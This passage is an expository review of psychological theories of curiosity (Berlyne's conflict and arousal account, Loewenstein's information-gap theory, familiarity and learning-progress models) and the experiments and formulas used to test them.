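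The formula covers three of the four criteria for conflict. Entropy reflects the number of responses and how evenly matched they are, and the mean reflects their strength. The formula leaves out the degree of incompatibility because it treats all responses as mutually exclusive. For example, "Venus" and "the second planet from the Sun" would count as competing responses even though they are the same answer.

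Using the mean also has the odd consequence that a faint extra possibility can make someone less curious. If the person torn between Venus and Mercury also thinks of Mars, with a strength of only 0.1, the entropy rises to 1.24 bits but the mean strength falls to 0.63, so the product drops from 0.90 to 0.79. By Berlyne's criteria, more competing responses should mean more conflict. Adding the strengths instead of averaging them would remove this problem.

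Ten and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty. When a name is on the tip of someone's tongue, the details they recall about the named person, such as job and appearance, usually don't conflict. Yet the students in Litman, Hutchins and Russon's study were most curious about answers that were on the tip of their tongue. Ten and colleagues conclude that conflict may be sufficient but not necessary to arouse curiosity.

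A defender of Berlyne could reply that in the tip-of-the-tongue state, wrong names often come to mind and compete with one another. If this competition causes the curiosity, people should be less curious when no wrong name occurs to them. Without evidence that they are, the tip-of-the-tongue state is a good reason to doubt that conflict underlies all curiosity.

### Arousal and the Wundt curve

Berlyne thought that conflict arouses curiosity. To explain how conflict moves anyone to act, he turned to *arousal*, the degree to which a person or animal is awake, alert or excited. Researchers can record signs of arousal in the brain's electrical activity, skin, muscles, heartbeat, breathing and pupils. Berlyne thought that arousal might be the same thing as drive, the force that earlier theorists believed was behind all motivated behavior. If so, psychologists could measure motivation directly.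 But he acknowledged that both concepts would need refining before anyone could tell how far they matched.

In the 1870s the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt proposed that many kinds of stimulation are pleasant at moderate intensities and become unpleasant when they are too strong. A bath, for example, becomes more pleasant as it gets warmer, until it is too hot. The graph of pleasantness against intensity, called the *Wundt curve*, rises to a peak and then falls below zero.

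Berlyne replaced intensity with *arousal potential*, the power of a stimulus to raise arousal. Novelty and the other collative variables contribute to it. Programmers have since written versions of the curve into artificial agents. Sun and colleagues explain the curve's shape by combining two systems, one that makes stimulation rewarding and one that makes it aversive. The curve turns downward where further stimulation adds more aversion than reward.

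The two sides of the curve lead to different kinds of exploration. A night guard with nothing to do is understimulated, and almost any activity would help, such as reading a magazine or walking around the building. Berlyne called this search for stimulation diversive exploration. If the guard then hears footsteps in an empty corridor, the sound raises arousal too high, and only information about the footsteps can settle what to do. Going to look is specific exploration.

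The guard might also run away. Berlyne regarded approach and flight as two ways of ending the same disturbance. Which one occurs depends on how disturbing the stimulus is, how aroused the person already is, and what the person is like. Summaries of the theory can therefore seem to disagree. Wu writes that too much stimulation produces anxiety, while Sun and colleagues write that high stimulation produces specific exploration. Both can happen above the peak, with flight more likely at the extreme.

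Berlyne's best evidence about arousal came from an accident in how rats were housed. In one experiment, some rats lived next to a room full of noisy counting equipment, while the others lived somewhere quieter. On training days, each rat spent half an hour in a box where a signal, either a brighter light or a buzzer, came on once a minute. For the next fifteen minutes, pressing a bar produced a signal, which was either the familiar one or a new one. Rats from the quieter housing pressed more for the new signal, but rats housed near the noise pressed more for the familiar one.

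Berlyne suggested that the noise had left the rats highly aroused. A new signal raises arousal more than a familiar one does, which would be pleasant for a calm rat but would push an agitated rat past the peak of the curve. To test this explanation, Berlyne and his colleagues gave some rats methamphetamine, a stimulant, and others an injection of salt water. Pressing the bar now changed the light. These were the average numbers of presses in a fifteen-minute training session:

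| | Methamphetamine | Salt water |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar light change | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| New light change | 3.9 | 11.7 |

The pattern was the same in test sessions, when pressing the bar no longer had any effect. Drugged rats pressed 13.9 times if trained with the familiar change and 6.5 times if trained with the new one, compared with 4.8 and 10.7 for the other rats. The drug thus reversed which change led to more pressing, whereas a drug that simply made rats more active should have increased both kinds of pressing. The reversal is also strong evidence because Berlyne had predicted it. But methamphetamine does more than raise arousal. The rats also had no particular question to settle, so the experiment concerns diversive exploration and not curiosity in Berlyne's sense.

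Experiments with people gave more mixed results. Knight describes a 1963 study in which Berlyne and Lewis raised people's arousal by playing white noise or by leading them to expect an electric shock or a memory test. These people more often chose to see the simpler of two patterns again, as the theory would suggest, but they also looked longer at all the patterns, including the complex ones.

In 2012, Jepma and colleagues used blurred pictures, as Berlyne had, in a brain-imaging study that offers possible signs of both conflict and relief. *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* (Erdemli, Audrin and Sander, 2025) reports that the blurred pictures activated the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with conflict and arousal. When the participants' curiosity was relieved, activity appeared in the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex,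 which researchers associate with reward.

If Berlyne's theory is right, we would expect this sequence of discomfort and reward. But Erdemli and colleagues cite the same study in support of Loewenstein's theory, in which curiosity is the unpleasant feeling of a gap in one's knowledge. The scans fit any theory in which curiosity is unpleasant and relieving it is rewarding, so they are weak evidence that conflict in particular arouses it.

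### Whether arousal is one quantity

The Wundt curve requires a single scale of arousal, but Berlyne and his colleagues never found one. Knight describes three of their studies that used similar patterns and reached different results. In 1963 a team led by Berlyne found more frequent skin responses to the complex or incongruous patterns, but only when people knew they would have to recognize the patterns later. In 1964 Berlyne and Lawrence measured skin responses, heart rate and blood volume in the finger, and found no difference in any of them between simpler and more complex patterns. In 1965 Berlyne and McDonnell recorded brain waves and found that complex patterns produced a longer period of alertness.

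Some measures may be more sensitive than others, which could explain why brain waves showed a difference that heart rate did not. But if people can be aroused according to one measure and not another, it is unclear which measure belongs on the graph. Without an agreed scale, researchers can also fit almost any result to the curve. If people explore more as patterns become more complex, a researcher can place the patterns below the peak, and if people explore less, past it. This criticism does not apply to the drug experiment, because Berlyne said beforehand which rats would be past the peak.

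This problem affects the rest of the theory less. An experimenter can count the parts of a pattern or calculate the entropy of a set of answers without measuring arousal. Conflict could also arouse curiosity even if arousal were several different things.

### Why people seek out conflict

Loewenstein's objection to drive theories, that people seek curiosity out, applies to Berlyne's theory too. According to Knight, Cantor similarly objected in 1963 that the theory does not explain why people approach a puzzling stimulus instead of avoiding it. Berlyne replied that approach and flight both end the disturbance. This may work for a stimulus that people come across by chance, but it cannot explain why someone would buy a detective novel.

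Berlyne's other reply was the *arousal jag*, a temporary rise in arousal followed by a fall. In this account, people put up with the tension because they enjoy the relief. According to Knight, Berlyne acknowledged in 1967 that the rise is a necessary part of the jag, but nobody had yet separated its effects from those of the fall. The reward could come from the rise, the fall or the change itself. Knight thinks the simplest assumption is that change is rewarding, since animals keep putting themselves in new situations.

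The Wundt curve suggests a different answer, that a moderate rise in arousal is itself pleasant. Readers would then enjoy the middle of a detective novel as well as the end. This is more plausible than the idea that they read the whole book only for the ending, but it conflicts with Berlyne's description of curiosity as a state of discomfort. He could keep both ideas only by saying that mild uncertainty is enjoyable and becomes uncomfortable as it grows. An experiment could help decide between the two answers by offering people mysteries they know have no ending, which nobody should want to read if all the pleasure comes from relief.

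Freedman, writing about responses to art, objects that Berlyne tied reactions too closely to the dimensions of the stimulus and neglected learned concepts such as values. This is partly unfair, because novelty and surprise depend on what a person has already learned, but values are missing from Berlyne's list. Someone may be equally unsure which of two strangers won a chess game and which of two friends did, yet be much more curious about the friends' game. The strength-times-entropy formula can allow for this if caring about a question makes its possible answers come to mind more strongly, and Ten and colleagues interpret mean strength as a kind of importance. Curiosity would then depend on the person's concerns as well as on the comparisons that define the collative variables.

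## Curiosity as awareness of a gap in knowledge

In 1994 Loewenstein proposed that curiosity is a feeling of deprivation that people have when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Learning the missing fact closes the gap and ends the feeling. For example, someone who recognizes all but one of the actors in a film may think about that actor all evening, then forget the name minutes after looking it up.

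Loewenstein wanted to explain three features of curiosity that earlier theories had not: it can be intense but short-lived, it makes people act on impulse, and satisfying it often disappoints. These features belong more to what Litman later called deprivation curiosity than to the pleasure of discovery. *The Desire for Knowledge and Wisdom* likewise connects information gaps with specific curiosity, and traces diversive curiosity to a broader wish to make sense of the world.

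### What people compare their knowledge with

The amount a person wants to know is their *reference point*. Loewenstein compares it to the standard by which people judge their own wealth, which is more often their neighbors' wealth than a billionaire's. Similarly, hardly anyone wants to know everything about birds, but someone may want to know the ones in their own garden.

Berlyne attributed curiosity to comparisons between parts of a stimulus, or between a stimulus and memory, while Loewenstein attributed it to a comparison between what a person knows and what they wish they knew. Two people may hear the same unfamiliar birdsong and be unable to name the bird, but if only one of them wants to know the garden birds, only that person has a gap. A gap also does not require conflict, since that person can notice that the name is missing without having rival names in mind.

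Loewenstein lists five situations that make people curious:

- They face a direct question, such as a riddle.
- They follow a series of events whose ending they don't know.
- Something violates their expectations.
- Somebody else has information that they lack.
- They have forgotten something they used to know.

Berlyne's variables cover only some of these. For instance, a sealed letter arouses more curiosity after a colleague has read it, even though it is no more novel or complex than before.

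Other evidence fits both theories. In one experiment that Loewenstein reviews, students worked in groups set up to produce either controversy or consensus. In the controversy groups, 45 percent of students gave up recess to watch a film, compared with 18 percent in the consensus groups. Berlyne would attribute the difference to conflict between beliefs. Loewenstein could reply that when classmates disagree, students notice that they may not know the answer.

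The size of a gap in knowledge depends on both the proportion and the number of missing items. Someone who knows four of the five US states on the Pacific and someone who knows 49 of all 50 states are each missing one state, but the first is missing 20% of the set and the second only 2%. Someone who knows 40 of the 50 states is also missing 20%, but has ten states left to learn.

Loewenstein's main prediction is that curiosity rises suddenly as people learn about a subject, when their attention switches from what they know to what they don't know. Beginners attend to what they know because they know too little to see what is missing. Curiosity ends when people close the gap, unless they raise their reference point. For example, a person who has learned all the state capitals may start to wonder why so many of them are small towns.

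This creates a problem for teachers, since the students who know least have the least desire to learn more. Loewenstein's remedy is to have people guess and then tell them whether they were right. In one experiment, people who guessed which states lie farthest east, north and south, and immediately learned how they had done, became more curious than people who had not guessed.

Two other experiments varied how much a piece of information would explain. In one, people uncovered more squares in a grid when the squares were parts of a picture of one large animal than when each showed a different animal. In the other, people preferred to learn the hidden rule that had produced a list of ten states over the rule that had produced a list of five. The number of missing facts cannot explain these results, because people could learn the same number of squares or rules either way. They seem to have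 wanted the information that would make sense of more.

### Attention multiplied by uncertainty

Golman and Loewenstein (2014), in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, express the theory mathematically. They distinguish *activated* questions, which a person is currently aware of, from *latent* questions, which the person could ask but has not thought of. An information gap is an activated question whose answer the person does not know. Latent questions arouse no curiosity, however little the person knows about the answers.

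Each activated question has an attention weight, and its uncertainty is the entropy of the possible answers. In the model, uncertainty is unpleasant in proportion to the attention it receives. The curiosity a piece of information arouses is therefore the relief it should bring, added up over all the questions it bears on:

curiosity = Σ (attention to a question × expected fall in its entropy)

Suppose a student could get any of four grades on an exam, all equally likely. The entropy is 2 bits, and learning the grade would remove all of it. A month before the exam, the student hardly thinks about the grade, so the attention weight might be 0.1 and curiosity 0.2. When the teacher walks in with the marked papers, the weight might be 0.9 and curiosity 1.8, although the student is no more uncertain. If the two higher grades would mean passing the course, the grade would also answer a second question,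 with an entropy of 1 bit. With an attention weight of 0.5 on that question, curiosity rises to 2.3.

Attention to a question depends on three things in this model. *Importance* is how much a person's well-being depends on the answer. *Salience* is how strongly the situation brings the question to mind, and it increases when other people know the answer. *Surprise* is how far new information has changed the person's beliefs.

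The formula closely resembles the strength-times-entropy formula for Berlyne's conflict. Golman and Loewenstein note that attention multiplied by entropy meets Berlyne's criteria for a measure of conflict. The theories differ mainly in the multiplier, which represents how strongly rival answers come to mind in Berlyne's theory and how much a person is thinking about the question in Golman and Loewenstein's.

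The formula alone does not predict that curiosity rises when people begin to learn. Learning lowers entropy, so curiosity grows only if attention increases faster than entropy falls. Ten and colleagues suggest that new knowledge could increase attention through importance or surprise. But Golman and Loewenstein define importance so that it falls as the range of likely outcomes narrows, and they assume that surprise fades. A lasting increase in attention would have to come from salience, which they take as given. Loewenstein's switch of attention is therefore still an assumption that researchers have to test.

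The model explains two other puzzles better. One is that people seek out curiosity, which Loewenstein had raised as an objection to drive theories. In Golman and Loewenstein's example, an art lover reads about an artist before an exhibition because the reading raises questions that the exhibition will answer. This resembles Berlyne's arousal jag, which also depends on the relief being worth the discomfort.

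The other puzzle is why satisfying curiosity disappoints. When people learn an answer, such as the details of a piece of gossip, surprise briefly draws more attention to it. Then the question stops mattering because nothing is left to find out, and attention falls below where it started.

Golman and Loewenstein also explain why people sometimes refuse free information, such as medical test results. Curiosity always gives people a reason to find out, but information also draws their attention to its subject, and they avoid thinking about things they expect to be bad. A professor who fears poor teaching ratings may be curious about them and still choose not to read them.

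### Confidence and curiosity about trivia

Kang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, tested whether partial knowledge makes people most curious. They scanned the brains of 19 students at the California Institute of Technology, who read 40 trivia questions and silently guessed each answer. The students rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 and their confidence in each guess from 0 to 100 percent, then saw the correct answer.

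The students were most curious when they were about 50 percent confident. The researchers fitted a curve in which P is confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and curiosity is in standard deviations from each student's average:

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

According to this curve, curiosity is about half a standard deviation below average when a student has no confidence in the guess, half a standard deviation above average at 50 percent confidence, and almost one standard deviation below average when the student is certain. For three quarters of the students, the estimated peak in curiosity was between 45 and 55 percent confidence. The correlation between curiosity and P(1 − P) was 0.44, so uncertainty about the guess accounted for about a fifth of the variation in curiosity. Much of the rest presumably came from some questions being on more interesting subjects than others.

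P(1 − P) measures uncertainty about whether one particular guess is right, not the entropy of all the possible answers. A student who has no idea which of a hundred instruments is correct can be almost sure that "oboe" is wrong, so P(1 − P) for that guess is close to zero, but the entropy is over 6 bits. Students with no confidence in their guesses had low curiosity, which is therefore evidence against the idea that curiosity simply rises with entropy. This result fits Loewenstein's claim that people need some knowledge before a gap bothers them.

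Curiosity was associated with reward-related brain activity, mainly in the left caudate, even after the researchers controlled for confidence and uncertainty. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, another part of the brain's reward system, was no higher with greater curiosity. Kang and colleagues conclude that curious people anticipate information as a reward. That is compatible with deprivation, since a hungry person also looks forward to food, but it does not show that the students felt deprived.

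In a second experiment, 16 students did the same task without a scanner, and 12 of them came back 11 to 16 days later for a surprise memory test. Among the questions they had originally got wrong, they remembered more of the answers they had been curious about. Their pupils had also widened in the second or two before those answers appeared. Golman and Loewenstein point out that wider pupils are a well-established sign of attention, which would help to explain the better memory.

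Rating curiosity takes little effort, so a third experiment tested whether students would give something up for the answers. Ten students had a limited number of tokens to spend on answers, and 20 others had to wait for them. In both groups, the more curious a student was about a question, the more likely they were to spend tokens or wait.

These experiments measured people's confidence but did not change it. A question about a familiar subject may produce both moderate confidence and strong curiosity without one causing the other.

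### Showing people what they don't know

Frede, Bardach and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, varied whether people could see the gaps in their knowledge. They ran two preregistered experiments, with plans published beforehand, on 501 and 511 people. Participants took an 18-question test on elephant conservation in Botswana, with three questions on the content of each of six short chapters. They then chose whether to read or skip each chapter.

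Before each choice, about half the participants saw a bar showing their knowledge of the chapter's topic as 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, based on their test answers. The control group saw only the topic. Everyone then took the same test again. In the second experiment, the researchers told people about this final test before they chose what to read.

The table compares people who saw the bar with people who did not. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds of reading a chapter were three times as high for those who saw the bar, which would raise a 50 percent chance of reading to 75 percent. The test gain is the extra improvement among people who saw the bar, out of three points per chapter.

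| Prior knowledge | Odds ratio for reading, experiment 1 | Odds ratio for reading, experiment 2 | Extra test gain, experiment 1 | Extra test gain, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.35 | 2.50 (not significant) | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 33% | 3.18 | 8.33 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.56 |
| 67% | 1.19 (not significant) | 3.67 | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |

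People were much more likely to read about a topic after learning that they knew a third of it, and much less likely after learning that they knew all of it. In the control group, where people had gaps of the same sizes but saw no bar showing them, prior knowledge made no significant difference to reading. This is good evidence for Loewenstein's claim that awareness of the gap matters, and not just the gap itself.

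The size of the effect is less certain because Frede and colleagues, as planned, analyzed only people who had read at least one chapter and skipped at least one. This left 235 participants in the first experiment and 229 in the second. The rule removed more people from the control groups, mainly because more of them read everything. In the first experiment, 100 of the 248 people in the control group read all six chapters, compared with 76 of the 253 who saw the bars. In the second, 130 of 255 people in the control group read them all, compared with 89 of the 256 who saw the bars.

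The odds ratios therefore leave out many of the most eager readers in the control group. The bars may have shifted people's reading toward the chapters they knew less about without making them read more overall. The researchers report that the main findings of the first experiment held when they included everyone, but that does not rule out such a shift.

The evidence on complete ignorance is also weak. Only 44 people in the first analysis and 45 in the second scored zero on any topic, partly because people could guess among four options on each question. Some people may also have read a chapter just to improve a low score, especially once they knew a second test was coming.

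### Closeness to an answer

The psychologist Janet Metcalfe and colleagues argue that people are most curious when they feel they almost know something, a state they call the *region of proximal learning*. McNeely-White and Cleary (2023), in *Piquing Curiosity*, describe the proposed process. When people face a question, they recall whatever they know that is relevant. If this produces an answer, they do not become more curious. If it doesn't, or if they find out that their answer was wrong, they judge how close they are to knowing it. They look for more information if the answer seems near, but if it seems far off, they give up and their mind wanders.

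Ten and colleagues express the theory as a two-part rule that does not include uncertainty. Until a person retrieves the answer, curiosity rises at an increasing rate as the feeling of familiarity grows. Once they retrieve it, curiosity drops to zero.

The tip-of-the-tongue state is the clearest case of almost knowing. Litman, Hutchins and Russon linked it to strong curiosity, but they used only 12 questions and let people look at as many answers as they liked. Metcalfe and colleagues later used 82 questions and let people see at most a tenth of the answers. When people could not recall an answer, they were twice as likely to ask for it if it was on the tip of their tongue. Loewenstein's theory can also explain this, since forgotten knowledge is one of the five situations he lists as arousing curiosity.

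McNeely-White and Cleary looked for the same effect in déjà vu, the feeling of having experienced something before despite knowing it is new. They showed 72 students video tours of virtual places, followed by tours of new places. Unknown to the students, half of the new places had the same layout as one from the first set, so a hedge garden might be arranged like a junkyard. For each new place, the students reported whether they felt déjà vu, rated their curiosity from 0 to 10, and tried to name the earlier place it resembled. They could also ask which earlier place it matched, but only six times in each half of the experiment.

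When students could not name a matching place, their median curiosity was 5.1 with déjà vu and 2.4 without it. They asked for the answer 35 percent of the time with déjà vu and 9 percent without. However, making a place's layout resemble that of an earlier one made no significant difference to curiosity in these cases.

They had more success with music. In a second experiment, 142 students listened to well-known tunes and then to the notes of tunes played in the wrong rhythm. They had heard the original of each tune three times, once or not at all. When they could not identify a tune, each increase in exposure raised curiosity by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points out of 10. The share of tunes for which they asked for the answer rose from 16 percent to 21 and then 26 percent. The researchers controlled familiarity in this experiment, so it probably caused some of the curiosity. The extra effect of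 hearing a tune three times was weaker when the analysis accounted for whether students had identified the original.

Uncertainty may also explain part of these results. Participants were offered the chance to learn whether the place or tune matched an earlier one, and which one. Someone with déjà vu has reason to wonder whether there is a match, while someone who feels no familiarity can assume there is none.

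### When a confident answer is wrong

Metcalfe and colleagues also studied people who think they know an answer and turn out to be wrong. As Frede and colleagues describe the research, people in ten experiments answered general knowledge questions and rated their confidence. Some then learned only whether they were right or wrong. Those who had been confident but wrong became much more curious about the correct answer, while those who were right lost their curiosity.

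A calculation shows why entropy alone cannot explain this. Suppose that a question has five possible answers, and that two people guess wrong, one confidently and one at random:

| | Confident person | Unsure person |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the guess | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Probability given to each other answer | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| Surprisal of learning that the guess is wrong | 3.3 bits | 0.3 bits |
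| Entropy afterward | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Both people are left with four equally likely answers, so they are equally uncertain. If the confident person is more curious, the cause must be something other than uncertainty. In Metcalfe's theory it is closeness, because someone confident enough to give an answer probably knows a good deal about the subject. In Golman and Loewenstein's theory it could be surprise, which draws attention to the question.

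McNeely-White and Cleary describe another result from Metcalfe's research that surprise cannot explain. People who were highly confident in their answer were more curious if it was wrong, even before they learned whether it was right. They seem to have sensed that something was missing. That sense could be a feeling of closeness, as Metcalfe thinks, or doubt that a confidence rating does not capture.

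### Where uncertainty and familiarity predict different things

When a person has no idea of the answer to a question, the entropy of the possible answers is at its highest, but nothing about the question is familiar. Such questions should therefore arouse the most curiosity if curiosity rises with uncertainty, and the least if it rises with familiarity. Two results favor familiarity. Kang's students were not very curious about such questions, and Litman's were less curious about them than about questions whose answers were on the tip of their tongue.

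The predictions also differ for someone who already has a likely answer in mind. As that person grows more confident, uncertainty falls, but the subject feels no less familiar. Kang's students became less curious as their confidence rose above 50 percent, as the uncertainty theory predicts. In Metcalfe's theory, curiosity ends once a person retrieves the answer, which could also explain the drop. But all the students had made a guess, including the most curious, so this explanation works only if retrieving an answer means being sure of it. In that case, Metcalfe's theory also depends on uncertainty.

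Frede's results are also evidence against closeness being the only cause of curiosity. People who saw the bars were more likely to read about topics they knew a third of than about those they knew two thirds of, with an odds ratio of 2.37 in both experiments. If being nearly finished made people curious, they should have preferred the topics they knew better. This evidence is weaker than Kang's, because knowing two facts about elephants does not make people feel they are about to recall a third.

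Together, the results fit a combination of the two theories better than either theory alone. Ten and colleagues suggest that familiarity could determine how much weight uncertainty gets. An unfamiliar question would then arouse little curiosity because people pay little attention to it, and a settled question would arouse little because no uncertainty is left. A name on the tip of the tongue would arouse more because it gets a lot of attention and is still missing. This weighting by familiarity would also supply the rise in attention that Golman and Loewenstein's formula requires.

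The combined theory is harder to refute, because a researcher could explain almost any result by assuming that attention was high or low. A fair test would need to measure attention separately, perhaps by pupil size, and vary familiarity while keeping uncertainty fixed. For example, people could read one sentence or a page about a stranger's life and then see four names, all equally likely to be the stranger's. The entropy would be 2 bits in both cases, so if the page made people more curious about the name, uncertainty could not be the reason.

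## Curiosity as a guide to what can be learned

If familiarity and uncertainty together arouse curiosity, one explanation is that curiosity leads people toward knowledge they can gain and are likely to use. On this view, novelty, uncertainty and complexity arouse curiosity because they are signs that there is something to learn. For example, a driver can learn more from an unfamiliar rattle than from the usual hum of the engine.

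This answer is compatible with Berlyne's theory of conflict and Loewenstein's theory of gaps, because it explains what curiosity is for and they explain what causes it. Ten and colleagues call the first kind of theory *normative* and the second kind *process*. Conflict, or the awareness of a gap, could be how people find what is worth learning.

### The value of knowledge

Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, work out what a person with limited time should explore. They suppose that the person will meet some things again and will gain something each time by responding correctly. The value of the person's knowledge, V, is the chance of responding correctly to whatever comes next:

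V = Σ pᵢcᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the next thing will be thing i, and cᵢ is the person's confidence, their estimate of the chance of responding to it correctly. Suppose a café has two customers. One makes 80 percent of the visits, and the barista remembers that customer's order 90 percent of the time. The other makes 20 percent of the visits, and the barista remembers the order half the time. The value of the barista's knowledge is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

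Another encounter with one thing raises confidence about that thing only. If h is the number of past encounters, the gain from a little more exposure is the probability of meeting the thing again multiplied by the growth of confidence. Dubey and Griffiths propose that curiosity approximately follows this gain:

curiosity = p × dc/dh

They also assume that confidence grows quickly at first and then more slowly, according to c = 1 − e^(−ah), where a is the learning rate. The growth of confidence is then a × e^(−ah), which equals a(1 − c), so:

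curiosity = a × p × (1 − c)

If the barista learns both orders at the same rate, the gain is proportional to 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the frequent customer and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the rare one, so the barista should be slightly more curious about the rare customer's order.

How curiosity varies from one thing to another depends on how p relates to past experience. If everything is equally likely to turn up next, p is the same for all things and curiosity falls in a straight line as confidence rises, so the newest thing should arouse the most curiosity.

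But often the things a person has met most in the past are the ones they will meet most in the future. Suppose that p is proportional to h. Rearranging the formula for confidence gives h = −ln(1 − c)/a, and putting this in place of p gives:

curiosity ∝ −(1 − c) ln(1 − c)

This is zero when the person knows nothing, because they will probably never meet the thing again, and zero when they know everything, because they have nothing left to learn. It peaks at a confidence c of about 0.63, where 1 − c = 1/e. The table shows both cases for a café with many customers and a learning rate of 0.5.

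| Past visits by a customer | Barista's confidence | Curiosity if all customers are equally likely to come next | Curiosity if frequent customers are more likely to come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The last two columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

Dubey and Griffiths give the example of someone in San Francisco, who will usually be more curious about the local weather than about the weather in Kakamega, a city in Kenya. If that person takes a job in Kakamega, their past experience is no longer a good guide to what they will need to know, and the unfamiliar city becomes the more interesting one.

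Kang's students were most curious at about 50 percent confidence, rather than the predicted 63 percent. The discrepancy is small because the predicted curve is fairly flat near its peak, with curiosity at 50 percent confidence still at 94 percent of its maximum.

### The shape of the learning curve

Curiosity can also peak at intermediate levels for a different reason. In 2006 Son and Sethi asked how students should divide their time among subjects to maximize their total test score. According to Ten and colleagues, their formula has the same form as Dubey and Griffiths's, but uses the importance of each subject instead of the probability of meeting it again.

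Son and Sethi showed that the best strategy depends on how people learn each subject. If the first hour brings the most improvement and each later hour brings less, students with equally important subjects should work on the newest one. But some skills have an S-shaped learning curve. A beginner at the violin, for example, may improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If b is the player's competence on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard S-shaped curve is:

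b = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(t − m)))

In this formula, t is practice time and m is when the player reaches half of full competence. The rate of improvement is a × b(1 − b), which is greatest when b is 0.5. At a competence of 0.1 or 0.9, the player improves about a third as fast.

Some things are harder to learn than others, so learning rates matter too. In Dubey and Griffiths's model, when p is the same for all things, the gain after h encounters is largest for things with a learning rate of 1/h. People with little experience should therefore be most curious about things they can learn quickly, and move on to harder things as they gain experience.

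### Experiments on usefulness

Dubey and Griffiths tested whether what people are curious about depends on which knowledge is useful. They had 303 people rate their confidence and curiosity about Kang's 40 trivia questions. People then saw the questions again and could reveal any answer by waiting ten seconds. Before this second round, they learned how the researchers would choose ten questions for a quiz that paid 8 cents per correct answer. For one group, the quiz would favor questions they had felt confident about. For the other group, all the questions were equally likely to come up.

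In the first round, both groups were most curious when they were moderately confident. In the second round, people whose quiz favored familiar questions kept this pattern. According to the fitted curve, they were about 15 percentage points more likely to reveal an answer at 50 percent confidence than at either extreme. The other group became less likely to reveal an answer as their confidence rose, by about 27 percentage points from no confidence to complete confidence.

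This is good evidence that usefulness affects which information people seek, but weaker evidence about curiosity. In the second group, each question had a one-in-four chance of appearing on the quiz, so an unknown answer was worth about 2 cents. Someone who only wanted the money would have behaved the same way. Dubey and Griffiths accept this because they count information-seeking as curiosity whether or not it serves another purpose.

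In a second experiment, 209 people had 30 guesses to practice three games. In each game they had to find the sequence of arrow keys that unlocked a box. The sequences had one key in the easy game, three in the medium game and six in the hard game. People had already tried each game briefly, and could win 25 cents by solving one of them afterward. The table shows the average number of practice guesses they spent on each game.

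| Group | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier guesses per game, each game equally likely to be the paid one | 6.7 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| Eight earlier guesses per game, each game equally likely | 4.2 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| Four earlier guesses per game, hard game 80 percent likely | 4.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

As the model predicts, people moved toward the hard game when they had more experience or were more likely to need it. The payment again makes it difficult to tell how much of this was curiosity.

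Spitzer, Janz and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information* by asking people how important each answer was and paying nothing for correct answers. They analyzed data from 41 people who read 20 of Kang's trivia questions and 38 others who read 20 questions about COVID-19. For each question, participants rated their curiosity, their confidence and the importance of knowing the answer, then chose whether to wait 5 to 25 seconds to see it.

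In both experiments, curiosity was highest at moderate confidence, but importance predicted curiosity better than confidence did. With each extra point on the seven-point importance scale, curiosity rose by roughly a third of a standard deviation for trivia and a quarter for COVID-19.

Spitzer and colleagues also expected importance to change the shape of the curve, and for trivia it did. Curiosity about unimportant answers peaked at moderate confidence, whereas curiosity about important ones was high at low to moderate confidence and then fell. For COVID-19 questions, curiosity fell more steeply with confidence when the answer was important, but the change in the curve itself was not significant. Importance may also be partly an effect of curiosity, since people who badly want an answer may decide that it matters.

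### Learning progress

To use Dubey and Griffiths's formula exactly, a person would have to know how quickly they will learn something before they have learned it. The *learning-progress hypothesis*, which Kaplan and Oudeyer proposed for humans after researchers had used the idea in learning machines, is simpler. It holds that people are curious about an activity to the extent that they have recently been getting better at it:

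curiosity ∝ recent performance − earlier performance

Seeking learning progress is different from preferring activities of intermediate difficulty. Someone who predicts the flips of a fair coin will be right about half the time, no matter how long they practice. If people were most curious about tasks they get right half the time, they would never tire of predicting the coin. But they make no progress at it, so according to the learning-progress hypothesis they will lose interest.

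Dubey and Griffiths say the hypothesis predicts that people always prefer intermediate difficulty. Ten and colleagues disagree, because the prediction depends on the learning curve. When people improve fastest at the beginning, the hypothesis predicts that they will prefer the newest activity, as in Son and Sethi's analysis.

An early test with adults failed to support the hypothesis. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2014 study by Baranes and colleagues in which people chose freely among 64 games. The progress they reported was unrelated to which game they chose next. They tended to move from easier games to harder ones and to prefer new games. But people may be poor judges of their own progress, so later researchers calculated it from performance.

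Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, analyzed data from 382 people who played a game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined which food they liked. In the second, they differed in two features but only one mattered, and in the third, the combination of two features mattered. The fourth family's preferences were random, so nobody could learn to predict them.

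After 15 required turns with each family, players had 250 turns to use as they liked. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible for a test, and gave the other 186 no goal. The players preparing for a test used 37 percent of their turns on the random family, compared with 23 percent for the others. Even without a goal, 52 players mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of those preparing for a test.

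The researchers then tried to predict each player's choices from the percentage of recent guesses that were correct and from learning progress, meaning the change in that percentage. A model with both quantities was best for 71 percent of the players preparing for a test and 74 percent of the others.

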